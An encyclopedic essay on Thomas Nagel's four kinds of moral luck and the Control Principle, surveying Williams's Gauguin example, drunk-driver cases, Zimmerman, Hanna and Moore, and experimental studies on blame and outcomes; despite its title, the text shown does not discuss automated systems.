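# Nagel's four kinds of moral luck and their application to automated systems

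## Nagel's problem: judging people for what they do not control

Moral luck is a problem in ethics about praise, blame and control. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they often blame one another for things that depend heavily on chance. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named the problem and gave it its modern form in 1976, and later writers have mostly followed Nagel's version. Nagel thought that luck affects moral judgment in four ways: through a person's character, the situations they face, the earlier causes of their actions, and the results of those actions.

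Two examples illustrate the belief about control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised January 2025) describes two drivers who take every precaution and obey every rule of the road, but a dog runs in front of one of the cars and dies. That driver may well feel terrible (Williams calls this agent-regret), but few people would think that driver morally worse than the other, since neither controlled what the dog did. Similarly, if a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, your urge to blame her goes away.

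### The Control Principle

Both reactions fit the Control Principle, a general rule that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that if two people differ only in things that neither of them controls, nobody should judge one morally better or worse than the other. Philosophers rely on the corollary because it lets them compare two people who differ in only one thing, which neither controls, and ask whether they deserve different verdicts, which they do not in the dog example.

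The principle applies to judgments of people, above all praise and blame. It doesn't apply to every use of "good" and "bad", since an earthquake is bad whether or not anyone controls it. Nagel (1979) writes in *Moral Luck* that to blame someone is to judge the person, "saying he is bad, which is different from his being a bad thing". Only that kind of judgment seems to lose its basis when the person turns out to have lacked control. People already accept involuntary movement, physical force and ignorance of the circumstances as excuses in everyday moral judgment.

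Nagel worries that people lack control in many other ways that nobody treats as an excuse. Suppose two people try with equal courage to rescue a man from a burning building. One brings him out alive and the other drops him from a twelfth-storey window. Nagel holds that what the two have done differs in a morally significant way, though success or failure nearly always depends partly on things the rescuer does not control. If he is right, ordinary judgment conflicts with the Control Principle.

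Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the idea that luck has no place in moral judgment. In 1785 he wrote that a good will is good because of its willing and not because of anything it brings about. Even if bad luck kept such a will from achieving anything, he wrote, it would still shine like a jewel that has its full worth in itself. He meant a will that summons every means in its power, not an idle wish. Nagel opens his essay with this passage and adds that Kant "would presumably have said the same about a bad will", so that a wicked plan would be just as wicked if it came to nothing.

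The assumption behind that "presumably" is more doubtful than it looks. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that the jewel passage is about how good a person's character is, not how much praise or blame the person deserves. Elsewhere Kant does hold people responsible for some results. A debtor who repays what he owes gets no credit if the money happens to make the creditor's fortune, but someone who does wrong may have to answer for the bad effects, even remote ones. Hartman concludes only that Kant wrote too little about moral luck to settle whether he accepted it. The "Kantian" view in this debate may therefore be simpler than Kant's own. Nagel's problem remains either way, because it depends only on the Control Principle and the fact that people find that principle hard to deny.

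### Williams's Gauguin and Nagel's reply

Nagel's essay began as a reply to "Moral Luck", a paper Williams wrote for a symposium that the Aristotelian Society published in 1976. Nagel revised the reply for his 1979 book *Mortal Questions*, and most people now read that version. The phrase "moral luck" was Williams's. In *Moral luck*, a postscript to the original paper, Williams (1995) recalls expecting the phrase to suggest an oxymoron, because part of the point of morality, as people usually conceive it, is to provide a shelter against luck.

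Williams's main example is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. In the revised text of the paper, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, this Gauguin cares about the people who have claims on him and knows that neglecting them will be grim. He goes off anyway to live the life he thinks will make him a real painter. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the gift, and Williams claims that only success could justify the choice.

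Williams thinks no moral rule could have justified Gauguin's decision to leave his family and paint before the outcome was known. A rule that excuses great artists would not have helped him decide, because he did not yet know whether he was one. A rule that excuses anyone convinced of his own greatness would reward self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable is, if anything, worse, because it suggests that Gauguin should have consulted professors of art.

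Not every failure counts against Gauguin in the same way. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, he has left his family for nothing, but he never finds out whether he was wrong to try. If he gets there, paints, and turns out to lack the talent, the failure is his own and he has no basis for thinking he was justified. Williams calls the injury extrinsic luck and the missing talent intrinsic luck. On his account, even if Gauguin succeeds, he may have no justification that his family is bound to accept.

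Nagel based his objection on this last point. If success does not allow Gauguin to justify himself to others, then his feelings about the decision may be very deep without being moral feelings, and the example does not show that morality is subject to luck. Nagel added that Gauguin could have stated a truly moral verdict before leaving, in conditional form: if I become a great painter, success will justify me, and if I don't, what I did is unforgivable. Williams replied that Nagel expected too much of justification. A politician can make a choice that the rest of us have reason to approve, and the people it cheated or injured can still have a valid complaint. But Williams allowed that perhaps Gauguin's justification is not a moral one, and the luck lies in how his life comes to stand in relation to morality.

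Nagel and Williams were asking different questions. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, describes Nagel's concerns as roughly internal to morality, since everyone agrees that a drunk driver has done wrong and the puzzle is whether killing someone makes him more blameworthy. Williams asked about the limits of morality, and whether luck could put a person partly beyond the usual moral criticism. He was also readier than Nagel to conclude that if morality cannot escape luck, we might consider giving up that notion of morality.

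Williams's argument has been criticized more harshly than Nagel's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls it "fairly unimpressive", arguing that whether Gauguin decided rationally depends on what he had reason to believe at the time, not on how his paintings turned out. If that criticism is right, it rules out justification after the fact, which Williams relied on. Nagel's problem does not depend on that idea, which is one reason to treat his version as the main one.

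### What counts as moral luck

According to Nagel, moral luck occurs when something significant about what a person does depends on things they do not control, and we still judge them morally for it. Read strictly, this only describes how we judge people. Someone could agree that we judge this way and argue that we should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adds the condition that we are *correct* to treat the person as an object of moral judgment. Under this stricter definition, which is the one mostly needed for the later debate, it is an open question whether moral luck exists.

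In *Moral Luck*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook of ethics, Khoury distinguishes luck in events from luck in what people deserve, and does so for each of Nagel's four kinds. Luck in results exists if the results of our actions depend partly on things we do not control, which they plainly do. *Moral* luck in results exists only if that luck can also change how blameworthy or praiseworthy we are. The careful drivers had different luck with the dog, but nearly everyone thinks they deserve the same verdict. If they do, there was no moral luck in their case.

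To exclude ordinary excuses, Hartman specifies in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* that the luck must also not undermine the person's responsibility. The push that sent the woman onto your toes was beyond her control and affects what she deserves, but it does so by clearing her of blame, which is consistent with the Control Principle. In a case of moral luck, the person would still be open to blame, and the uncontrolled factor would change how much of it was due.

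"Luck" here means the absence of control, which doesn't quite match everyday usage. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody controls the sunrise, yet it sounds odd to call yourself lucky that the sun rose this morning. For reasons like this, some philosophers prefer a richer notion of luck. Their proposals matter for the general theory of luck, but Nagel described a conflict between judgment and control, which would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "luck".

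### The four kinds and their names

Nagel lists constitutive luck first. This is luck in the kind of person you are, which takes in your inclinations, capacities and temperament as well as what you deliberately do. Next comes luck in your circumstances, meaning the problems and situations you face, as when ordinary Germans met a moral test under the Nazis that people in other countries never had to take. Then there is luck in how earlier events determine what you do, which Nagel connects with the old problem of free will. Last on the list is luck in the way your actions and projects turn out. (When he goes on to discuss the four he changes the order, starting with results and finishing with free will.)

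Only some of the labels now used for the kinds of moral luck are Nagel's. "Constitutive luck" appears in the body of his essay, but he probably took it from Williams, who seems to have used it more broadly. "Circumstantial luck" is Nagel's as well, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Daniel Statman, who edited a 1993 anthology on the subject. Nagel's main text refers to "luck in one's circumstances", but two of his endnotes in the 1979 version use "circumstantial luck".

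Nagel described the other two kinds but did not name them. Hartman traces "resultant luck" to a 1987 article by Michael Zimmerman and "causal luck" to Statman's anthology. Other writers have used "consequential", "situational" and "determining" luck, and some call resultant luck "outcome luck".

### Why Nagel will not drop the principle

The Control Principle conflicts with our judgments in a great many cases, which suggests that it may be wrong. Perhaps it was a reasonable first guess that holds when someone is shoved or has a spasm, but philosophers applied it too broadly. One could look for a more precise condition that identifies only the kinds of missing control that excuse people.

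Nagel rejects this escape because we do not hold the principle merely as a generalization from clear cases. It also "seems correct in the further cases" as soon as someone describes them. Suppose that both rescuers in the burning building took exactly the same care, and one lost his grip when a floorboard gave way. Most people who hear this start to doubt that the two men deserve different verdicts. Their doubt comes directly from the lack of control in this case, rather than from a theory they want to protect. Nagel thinks that our ordinary idea of moral assessment, combined with a fuller account of the facts, therefore undermines our moral judgments, until almost nothing a person does seems to be under that person's control.

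Nagel compares this problem with scepticism about knowledge, the view that nobody really knows anything. Good sceptical arguments take the ordinary ways in which people challenge a claim to know something and apply them consistently until no claim survives. They would be easy to dismiss if they relied instead on an absurdly high standard that the sceptic had made up. Nagel also sees a closer parallel, because both problems concern control. Causes inside and outside us produce our beliefs. We can check those causes for sources of error, but the conclusions we reach by checking also come partly from influences we do not control, and checking again raises the same difficulty. If any of our beliefs are true, that begins to look like a matter of biological luck.

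One obvious reply, which Nagel considers, is to "brazen it out" and insist that people are responsible for what they actually do, however much of it depended on luck. The matching view about knowledge is that a true belief formed in the right sort of way counts as knowledge, even if the knower did not control every part of the process. In the reply's favour, Nagel notes that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for brilliant reasoning that turns out to be wrong. He objects, however, that the reply does not explain why we ever felt the need to subtract luck from what a person has done. The objection is fair, but it does not prove the Control Principle, since a critic could answer it by explaining the principle's appeal without endorsing it.

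Williams had doubts about the comparison. He agreed that the two problems start from similar ideas, since we expect a person who knows something to be right by more than accident. But he thought scepticism proceeds very differently in the two cases and is not equally effective in both.

People's reactions to examples challenge Nagel more directly. His argument needs the Control Principle to remain convincing when it is extended from results to character, and Khoury reports that for many people it does not. Many find it strongly intuitive that two equally negligent drivers are equally responsible even if only one of them kills somebody. Far fewer are inclined to say the same of two men when one's lucky constitution made him a compassionate schoolteacher and the other's unlucky constitution made him a sadistic murderer. This counts against Nagel's claim that the principle seems right wherever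 we extend it. It does not yet supply the finer condition that he thought we could not have, because the Control Principle as it stands does not distinguish between where a pedestrian happens to be walking and how a murderer came to be cruel.

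## Luck in how actions turn out

Nagel's discussion of resultant luck covers three types of case. In the simplest, someone attempts something and either succeeds or fails. Courts punish attempted murder less severely than murder, even when the two assailants had the same motives and plans. Nagel notes that an attempt may fail purely by chance, for example because the victim was wearing a bullet-proof vest under a coat or a bird flew into the bullet's path.

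In cases of negligence, nobody intends harm. Suppose a parent carelessly leaves the bath running with a baby in it, then remembers and runs upstairs. Before he reaches the bathroom, he knows that if the baby has drowned, he has done something awful, and that if it hasn't, he has merely been careless. Nagel takes both verdicts to be real moral judgments rather than passing moods, because anyone could state them before finding out which one applied.

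Decisions under uncertainty are a more extreme case, because the result can turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. The Decembrists were Russian officers who led their troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825. Nagel thinks they would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. In 1938, Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Nagel doubts that anyone would remember Munich as a great moral disaster. Nagel also thinks some acts are too bad or too risky for any result to justify them.

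For attempts and negligence, Nagel suggests that a person's overall culpability is roughly the product of the mental fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This works for a faultless driver, whose culpability is zero however terrible the accident. It works less well for a careless driver who harms nobody, because Nagel thinks this driver deserves a little blame. He also admits that the formula does not easily explain cases like the Decembrists, where the verdict can change from positive to negative.

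David Enoch argues that we can judge such decisions without waiting for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how rational the choice was from the odds the coach faced, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch thinks moral assessment could work the same way. He also thinks we have reason to want it to, because how well people act in the circumstances they face predicts their future behaviour better than one result does. Nagel had already accepted that we can assess a decision by what the person could have known at the time. But he denied that this is the whole of the moral verdict, and the coach example does not settle whether he was right.

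### Four drivers

Later writers often retell Nagel's driving cases and sometimes merge them. One of his drivers recklessly runs a red light. Another is a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently and kills a child when he has to stop suddenly. A third has had too much to drink and swerves onto the pavement, where there may or may not be pedestrians. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) merges the last two in its opening case, in which Sally drives home drunk and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car.

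Williams's lorry driver differs from all of these because he runs over a child through no fault of his own. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), treats him and Nagel's truck driver as the same example and assumes that the driver was slightly negligent about his brakes.

Treating two drivers who are both at fault as one case does little harm, but the difference between a careless driver and a faultless one matters a great deal. Nagel says a faultless driver will feel terrible but have nothing to reproach himself for, so this is "not yet a case of moral bad luck". For Nagel, bad results can increase a driver's blame only if the driver was already at least a little to blame.

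### The drunk driver with and without a pedestrian

In Hartman's version of the drunk-driver case, two women, whom he calls Killer and Merely Reckless, each drive home drunk from a party, swerve, and hit the kerb. Killer hits and kills a pedestrian standing there, but Merely Reckless hits no one because the kerb is empty.

For the comparison to work, the two drivers must be equal in every way that could bear on fault. Both want to get home and neither wants to hurt anyone. Both have drunk the same amount, know it, and drive anyway. They must also impose the same risk, which is harder to keep equal than it looks. If one in every thousand such journeys kills somebody, each woman's risk of killing someone was one in a thousand when she set off. Somebody who estimates the risk afterwards will reach a much higher figure for Killer, but only by taking into account that a pedestrian was there, which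 was supposed to be a matter of luck.

Killer has killed a pedestrian. She may face a charge of manslaughter, and the victim's family has a complaint against her that nobody has against Merely Reckless. The two sides in the debate can agree about this, but they disagree about whether Killer also deserves more blame. The Control Principle implies that she does not, because neither woman controlled who was on the kerb. Nagel thinks that we ordinarily judge otherwise, and that a driver in Merely Reckless's position will blame herself much less, as will other people.

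The Control Principle requires that we blame the two drivers equally, but it doesn't determine how much. Perhaps we should be much harsher on drunk drivers who get home safely, or more lenient with those who kill.

### Outcomes as evidence

One way to deny resultant moral luck is to say that outcomes matter only as evidence. We rarely know exactly what other people intended or how committed they were. A completed murder is some evidence of a serious and fully formed plan, and we usually have less such evidence when an attempt fails. On this view, if we knew that two would-be murderers had the same intentions and resolve, we would stop judging them differently.

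The evidential argument is plausible for many real cases, but Nagel chose examples in which the outcome is very weak evidence about the agent. We learn nothing about a gunman's resolve from the fact that a bird flew into the path of his bullet. A defender of the argument could reply that we react to outcomes out of habit, because they are informative in most cases we meet.

Self-blame is harder to explain in this way. Killer can know what she intended without causing a death. She might learn from the crash how drunk she was, but Merely Reckless hit the same kerb and could have learned the same thing. If Killer is still right to blame herself more, it is not because she has better evidence about her own state of mind.

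### Responsible for more, but not more to blame

Michael Zimmerman accepts that the death makes a moral difference, but he distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Scope is what a person is responsible for, and degree is how blameworthy or praiseworthy the person is. Killer is responsible for a death and Merely Reckless is not, so the scope of their responsibility differs. Zimmerman holds that they are nevertheless blameworthy to the same degree. (He extends this approach to other kinds of luck as well.)

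The distinction lets us keep the Control Principle and still say that Killer did something worse. But people who believe in resultant moral luck will ask why responsibility for a death does not make her more blameworthy. Zimmerman answers that luck cannot affect the degree of responsibility, which they deny. He has shown that his position is consistent, but he needs a further reason to persuade them.

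In 2024, Matt Talbert argued against this kind of moral luck with an example of two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in another it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger part in the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. He infers that the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect how much blame the person deserves, and that the outcome therefore doesn't either.

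The last step is the weak point, because someone could hold that it matters a great deal whether you helped cause a death, but not how large your share was.

### Agent-regret and the virtue of taking responsibility

Another explanation is that we confuse blame with something that resembles it. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, compares agent-regret with two more familiar feelings, regret and remorse. A bystander who hears about the lorry driver's accident can regret it, in the sense of wishing it had not happened. Only people who believe they did wrong can feel remorse, and it commits them to making amends. Agent-regret is like remorse because only the person who did the thing can feel it, but it does not involve believing that one was at fault.

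The lorry driver therefore wants to apologize and to make up for the death himself. On Williams's account, a payment from a common insurance fund would not satisfy him, even if it gave the parents the same amount. We will try to tell him that he has nothing to apologize for, but we would think something was wrong with him if he had already worked that out and felt fine.

Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel agent-regret. Sussman considers this less decisive as an argument that agent-regret is rational, because a feeling can be irrational and still be part of a good character. He still concludes that there are good reasons to accept it as a rational attitude, distinct from both regret and remorse.

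Wolf develops a related idea about drivers who are at fault. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including those for which one is not to blame. She compares it to generosity because it involves giving more than justice demands. If Killer has this virtue, she will feel and do much more than Merely Reckless, and we would think less of her if she didn't. Some philosophers who deny resultant moral luck believe we mistake this reasonable expectation for a judgment that Killer is more blameworthy.

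Darren Domsky objects that we not only want Killer to take the death harder but also judge that she is more to blame, and the virtue Wolf describes does not explain that judgment. The legal philosopher Michael Moore goes further and sees no good reason to deny that Killer is more blameworthy once we agree that it is appropriate for her to blame herself more.

Moore's objection is stronger against some versions of the idea than others. If the appropriate feeling is self-blame, it is hard to see how she could be right to feel it unless she deserved blame. But the lorry driver has good reason to apologize and make amends without deserving any blame. A careless driver could have those same reasons in addition to deserving blame for being careless.

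### Murder and attempted murder

United States law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, which may also mislead us into assuming that murderers deserve more blame. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, asked why a criminal should receive a lighter sentence because his attempt failed by accident, when he may be just as dangerous and wicked as one who succeeded. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some cases.

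There may be good reasons, unrelated to blame, to punish completed crimes more severely than failed attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the balance between deterrence and privacy as one. If such reasons justify the practice, we cannot infer from the harsher sentences for murder that a murderer is morally worse than someone who tries to kill and fails.

That is a good reason not to rely on the law as evidence for moral luck, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why people believe in moral luck. Several of Nagel's examples have little to do with criminal law, including Chamberlain at Munich and a person who introduces two friends hoping they will marry. The belief could also shape the law, if legislators punish murder more heavily than attempted murder because they already think it is morally worse.

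### Moore's defence of resultant moral luck

Moore argues that people who cause harm are more blameworthy than people who merely risk it, because this best explains how we react to outcomes. We resent people more when they cause harm than when they only risk it, and we feel more guilt when we cause harm ourselves. When we are making a decision, we also feel that its consequences will affect the moral quality of what we choose.

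Moore also thinks that Nagel uses "luck" and "control" in unusual senses. Suppose a gunman hits his target on a calm day. He did not control the weather, and a hurricane-force wind would have blown the bullet off course, but nobody would ordinarily call him lucky or say that he was not in control of the shot. Moore suggests that morality should be immune to freakish events, and that we mistake this sensible idea for the much stronger Control Principle. This accounts for the gunman, but its implications for Killer are less clear, since neither an empty pavement nor a pedestrian is freakish.

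Moore also argues that anyone who accepts other kinds of moral luck has to accept resultant luck too, since "luck is luck". Hartman agrees that resultant moral luck exists but calls the underlying assumption dubious, because the kinds might differ in a morally relevant way.

Michael Otsuka suggests a more precise replacement for the Control Principle. On his view, people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. If they take a wrongful risk instead, the resulting harm can make them more blameworthy. Killer could have called a taxi, so the death counts against her, whereas the lorry driver had done everything he should. This matches Nagel's verdicts on the drivers well.

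Otsuka supports his view by arguing that someone whose dog was killed by a reckless driver can reasonably resent the driver more than someone whose dog escaped can. A critic can reply that the extra resentment is understandable but unjustified, or that it reflects how much the driver is responsible for, not how blameworthy he is. Moore's argument faces the same reply. Both arguments depend on our reactions to outcomes being a good guide to what people deserve, so it matters what those reactions are and what produces them.

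### Experiments on blame and outcomes

Kneer and Machery tested whether people blame unlucky agents more than lucky ones. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their first scenario resembles Nagel's bath example. A mother tells her two-year-old son to stand near the tub while she answers the phone, and leaves him alone for five minutes. In one version he has drowned when she returns, and in the other he is standing where she left him.

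In one study, 196 people each read only one version. In another, 95 people read both and rated the two mothers separately on seven-point scales. The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, the gap between average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Judgment | Effect when people read one version | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
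|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The outcome still affected the average blame rating when people read both versions, but only because of a small minority. The results were similar for a toymaker who uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination without testing it. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed him equally whether or not children died, but only 55% gave him equal punishment.

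Kneer and Machery asked 566 people further questions about the mother to find out why people who read a single version reacted to the outcome. The outcome did not significantly affect what people thought she knew or believed. But those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for the others, and agreed more strongly that she should have realized the danger, meaning they thought she had been more negligent. In the toymaker study, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame once the researchers adjusted for perceived negligence and probability, though part of its effect on punishment remained.

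A weakness of these studies is that people answered the questions about negligence after making their moral judgments. Some may have decided that the mother was to blame and then adjusted their other answers to fit. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) asked about probability and negligence first and still found that these judgments accounted for the effect on blame. This study was one of ten, with 2,043 participants in total.

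Kneer and Skoczeń's main scenario is about a farmer who spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. The outcome affected blame more in this scenario, with a *d* of 0.70 among 169 people who read one ending and 0.49 among 84 who read both. Most of those who read both endings blamed the farmer equally in each, but Kneer and Skoczeń call this only tentative evidence that people's concept of blame ignores outcomes.

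Punishment follows a different pattern from blame. In *They should have known better*, Nobes and Martin asked people about a driver and found that most assigned high levels of punishment only if she had been negligent and the outcome was bad. This is close to Nagel's idea of multiplying fault by harm, though he applied it to blame. The difference also suggests, contrary to the legal explanation of moral luck, that people do not simply confuse blame with punishment.

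Kneer and Machery attribute the effect on blame mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once we know it happened. The effect could also be partly rational, since an accident is some evidence that the situation was dangerous. Nobes and colleagues (2023), who likewise found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, discuss both explanations. Either one supports a version of the evidential argument in which people use outcomes to judge how careless someone was rather than what they intended. Neither would justify blaming Killer more than Merely Reckless, because both took the same risk by stipulation.

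Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant moral luck may not exist, since most people do not share the intuition that creates it. Their results count against Nagel's description of ordinary judgment and against Moore's claim that greater blameworthiness best explains how we react. But the results come from Americans who read short stories online. Reading two nearly identical stories together may also encourage people to answer consistently, whatever they would feel about a real death. The wording of the questions may also matter. The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who had found larger effects of outcomes on blame, pointed out that his questions used the word "blame", while Kneer and Machery asked whether people were "blameworthy".

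Better surveys could resolve those doubts, but they could not establish what Killer deserves. If most people had blamed her more, defenders of the Control Principle would have said that the majority was wrong. Moore can likewise say that the majority who blame both drivers equally are wrong, but he would then need an argument for resultant moral luck that does not start from people's ordinary reactions.

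## Luck in circumstances, character and prior causes

Someone who thinks Killer and Merely Reckless deserve the same blame will probably say that we should judge people by their intentions. Adam Smith held this view in the eighteenth century, although he admitted that hardly anyone's feelings about real cases follow it. But luck can also affect what people intend. Nagel borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a coughing fit, which can interfere with a decision as surely as it can spoil a shot.

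### The collaborator and the emigrant

A more serious problem is that many people never face the situation in which they would have formed a bad intention. Nagel describes a man who leads a quiet life in Argentina but might have become a concentration camp officer had he not left Germany on business in 1930. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, he leaves in 1929 and has exactly the same dispositions as a man who stayed and collaborated with the Nazis.

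If we judge these two men only by their intentions, we still have to judge them differently, because the collaborator intended to do terrible things and the emigrant did not. But the emigrant lacked those intentions only because business took him abroad. So either the collaborator has had bad moral luck, or he is no more blameworthy than the emigrant. Nagel thinks we ordinarily accept moral luck, and writes that "we judge people for what they actually do or fail to do." We hold most Germans of the time culpable for failing to oppose the regime, but not people in other countries, even those who would have behaved just as badly.

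How convincing this is depends on what the collaborator did. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck, Andrew Latus first imagines that the collaborator gleefully shot hundreds of people as a camp guard. We may then be willing to call the emigrant an undiscovered monster who deserves the same verdict. Latus then imagines that the collaborator only refused to shelter a Jewish family. Many of us cannot be confident that we would have done better, and it is much harder to believe that everyone who would have failed is as blameworthy as someone who did.

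Hartman adds two more women to the drunk-driving case. The first, No Start, gets drunk and gets into her car, but the engine fails and she has to take a taxi. The second, Works Tonight, has the same character as the others and would have driven home drunk from the party, but her employer called her in to work.

Norvin Richards would judge all these people by what they would have done in other situations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his view, people's deeds are usually our best evidence of this. On this view, the emigrant deserves the same treatment as the collaborator, but we know too little about him to give it. This extends the evidential argument from results to circumstances.

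### Blameworthy, but not for anything

Michael Zimmerman turned Richards's idea into a general theory. In his example of two assassins, George shoots and kills his target, but Georg cannot fire because a truck blocks his view. We can at least blame Georg for planning a murder, but the emigrant planned nothing of the kind. Zimmerman accepts that the emigrant is responsible for nothing, so the scope of his responsibility is zero. He still holds that the emigrant is as blameworthy as the collaborator, because the emigrant would freely have done the same things in the same circumstances.

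Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, explains why people who reject circumstantial moral luck need the strange claim that Georg is more blameworthy because of what he would have done. If George and Georg must be equally blameworthy, we could lower George's blame to whatever Georg deserves for his plans. But for anything a person does, we can imagine a counterpart whom circumstances prevented from doing it, so if we lowered the blame every time, nobody would be blameworthy for anything they did. The alternative is to raise Georg's blame to George's level, and only what Georg would have done seems able to justify that.

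Hanna thinks this fact does not justify it. His first example is Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy avoids driving past because he knows he would give in if it were open. It seems wrong to blame him as if he had broken his promise. A defender of Zimmerman could reply that what we would do in a situation counts against us only if we have no control over whether we end up in it. But then, if the McDonald's closed down, Jimmy would suddenly become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker. That is absurd, and it would also be a case of moral luck.

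Jenny, another of Hanna's characters, grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would collaborate under a regime like the Nazis'. Hanna denies that this makes her as culpable as a real collaborator, because he holds that people are culpable only if they fail to respond to good reasons. Jimmy may have good reason to work on his self-control, since he could easily find himself outside the restaurant one day, but Jenny has no comparable reason to prepare for a dictatorship. Zimmerman would presumably judge Jenny and the collaborator alike, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the disagreement as a clash of intuitions. Hanna's point about reasons gives his side some support beyond intuition, though Zimmerman need not accept it.

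Another objection is that there may be no fact about what Georg would have done. If his choice was free, perhaps we can say only that he might have fired and might not have. Zimmerman answers that we can still say what Georg would probably have done. If there was a 99% chance that Georg would have fired, Zimmerman thinks, he either bears 99% of George's responsibility or is 99% likely to be just as responsible. Hanna replies that if Georg might have held his fire, luck is no longer the only difference between the two men. Suppose the truck moves and Georg decides not to shoot. If he was 99% as responsible as a murderer while he waited, he has absolved himself simply by not shooting, which Hanna also finds absurd.

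Hanna thinks we can accept circumstantial moral luck without giving up the Control Principle. The collaborator did not control whether he was in Germany when the Nazis took power, but he did control whether he collaborated. The emigrant did nothing similar for us to assess. Judging the two men differently conflicts only with a supposed corollary of the principle, that people who differ merely by luck deserve the same verdict. Hanna argues that this corollary does not follow from the principle, and that those who defend the corollary rarely offer any argument for it except an appeal to fairness.

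### Luck in character

Even if we could judge people by what they would have done, luck would still affect our judgments, because what people would have done depends on their temperament and upbringing. Hartman's last driver, Scarred Childhood, lost her father to a drunk driver and subconsciously adopted a policy of never driving drunk. Without that trauma, she would have driven home drunk like the others.

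The paper *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* discusses the real case of Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 whose parents soon separated. Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. Suppose their parents had tossed a coin to decide which twin went to Germany, and that each would have turned out much like the other if the coin had landed differently. The Control Principle's corollary then implies that we should not think worse of Stöhr than of Yufe for the character he developed.

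Nagel points out that we judge people's characters even when they behave well. We think less of an envious man for hating his rivals' success, even if he congratulates them warmly and does nothing to spoil it. Kant found such judgments incoherent. He argued that virtue is required of everyone, so everyone must be able to achieve it by making the right choices, whatever their temperament. On his view you can regret lacking a generous spirit, but it makes no sense to condemn yourself for it. Nagel replies that even if Kant's argument persuades us, these judgments "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over".

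Some judgments of character that depend on luck may be harmless. We can describe a man as envious without saying that he deserves blame. Hanna reports that Zimmerman draws this distinction and allows luck to affect how admirable or reprehensible people are, but not how praiseworthy or blameworthy they are. The distinction explains how we can judge an envious man who behaves well, but it does not settle whether we can blame a man who runs away instead of saving his child because of cowardice he did not choose.

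Zimmerman treats character in such cases as he treated the truck. Suppose an insult drives George to kill someone. Georg's enemy insults him too, but Georg does nothing because he is timid, thick-skinned or deaf. If Georg had no control over this feature and would freely have killed his enemy without it, Zimmerman holds that he is as blameworthy as George. By the same reasoning, Scarred Childhood is as blameworthy as Merely Reckless.

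This reasoning fails for traits that are essential to a person. If Georg could not exist without a certain trait, we cannot ask what he would have done without it. Zimmerman doubts that timidity is such a trait, but he concedes that the role of luck in moral responsibility "may not be entirely eliminable".

Nicholas Rescher argued that nobody can be lucky or unlucky in their essential traits, because "identity must precede luck". Hartman objects that Zimmerman cannot use this reply, because Zimmerman defines luck as lack of control, and people do not control their essential traits any more than their other inherited ones. Latus thinks that once we find luck in character, we cannot set character aside too, because no person would be left to judge.

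### Prior causes and free will

Nagel asks how we could be responsible even for the bare act of will if it results from earlier circumstances outside the will's control. This is why he identifies causal luck with the problem of free will. If determinism is true, past events and the laws of nature make everything we do inevitable, and many philosophers think that nobody could then act freely or deserve blame.

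Zimmerman also applies his argument here. Suppose Georg's history made it inevitable that he would not kill. If he would freely have killed given a different history, then on Zimmerman's view he is as responsible as if he had killed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, this makes all of us blameworthy and praiseworthy in ways we have never imagined. Our everyday judgments of people would then be radically incomplete, even when they were correct. Readers who find that incredible may take it as a reason to doubt the principle Zimmerman started from.

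Latus calls causal luck redundant because constitutive luck covers what we are, circumstantial luck covers what happens to us, and nothing else seems to help determine what we do. He thinks Nagel included the category only to show the connection with free will. Latus also denies that moral luck is just the free will problem under another name. If Jane wins the lottery this weekend, she is lucky, even if somebody in 1897 could have predicted her win.

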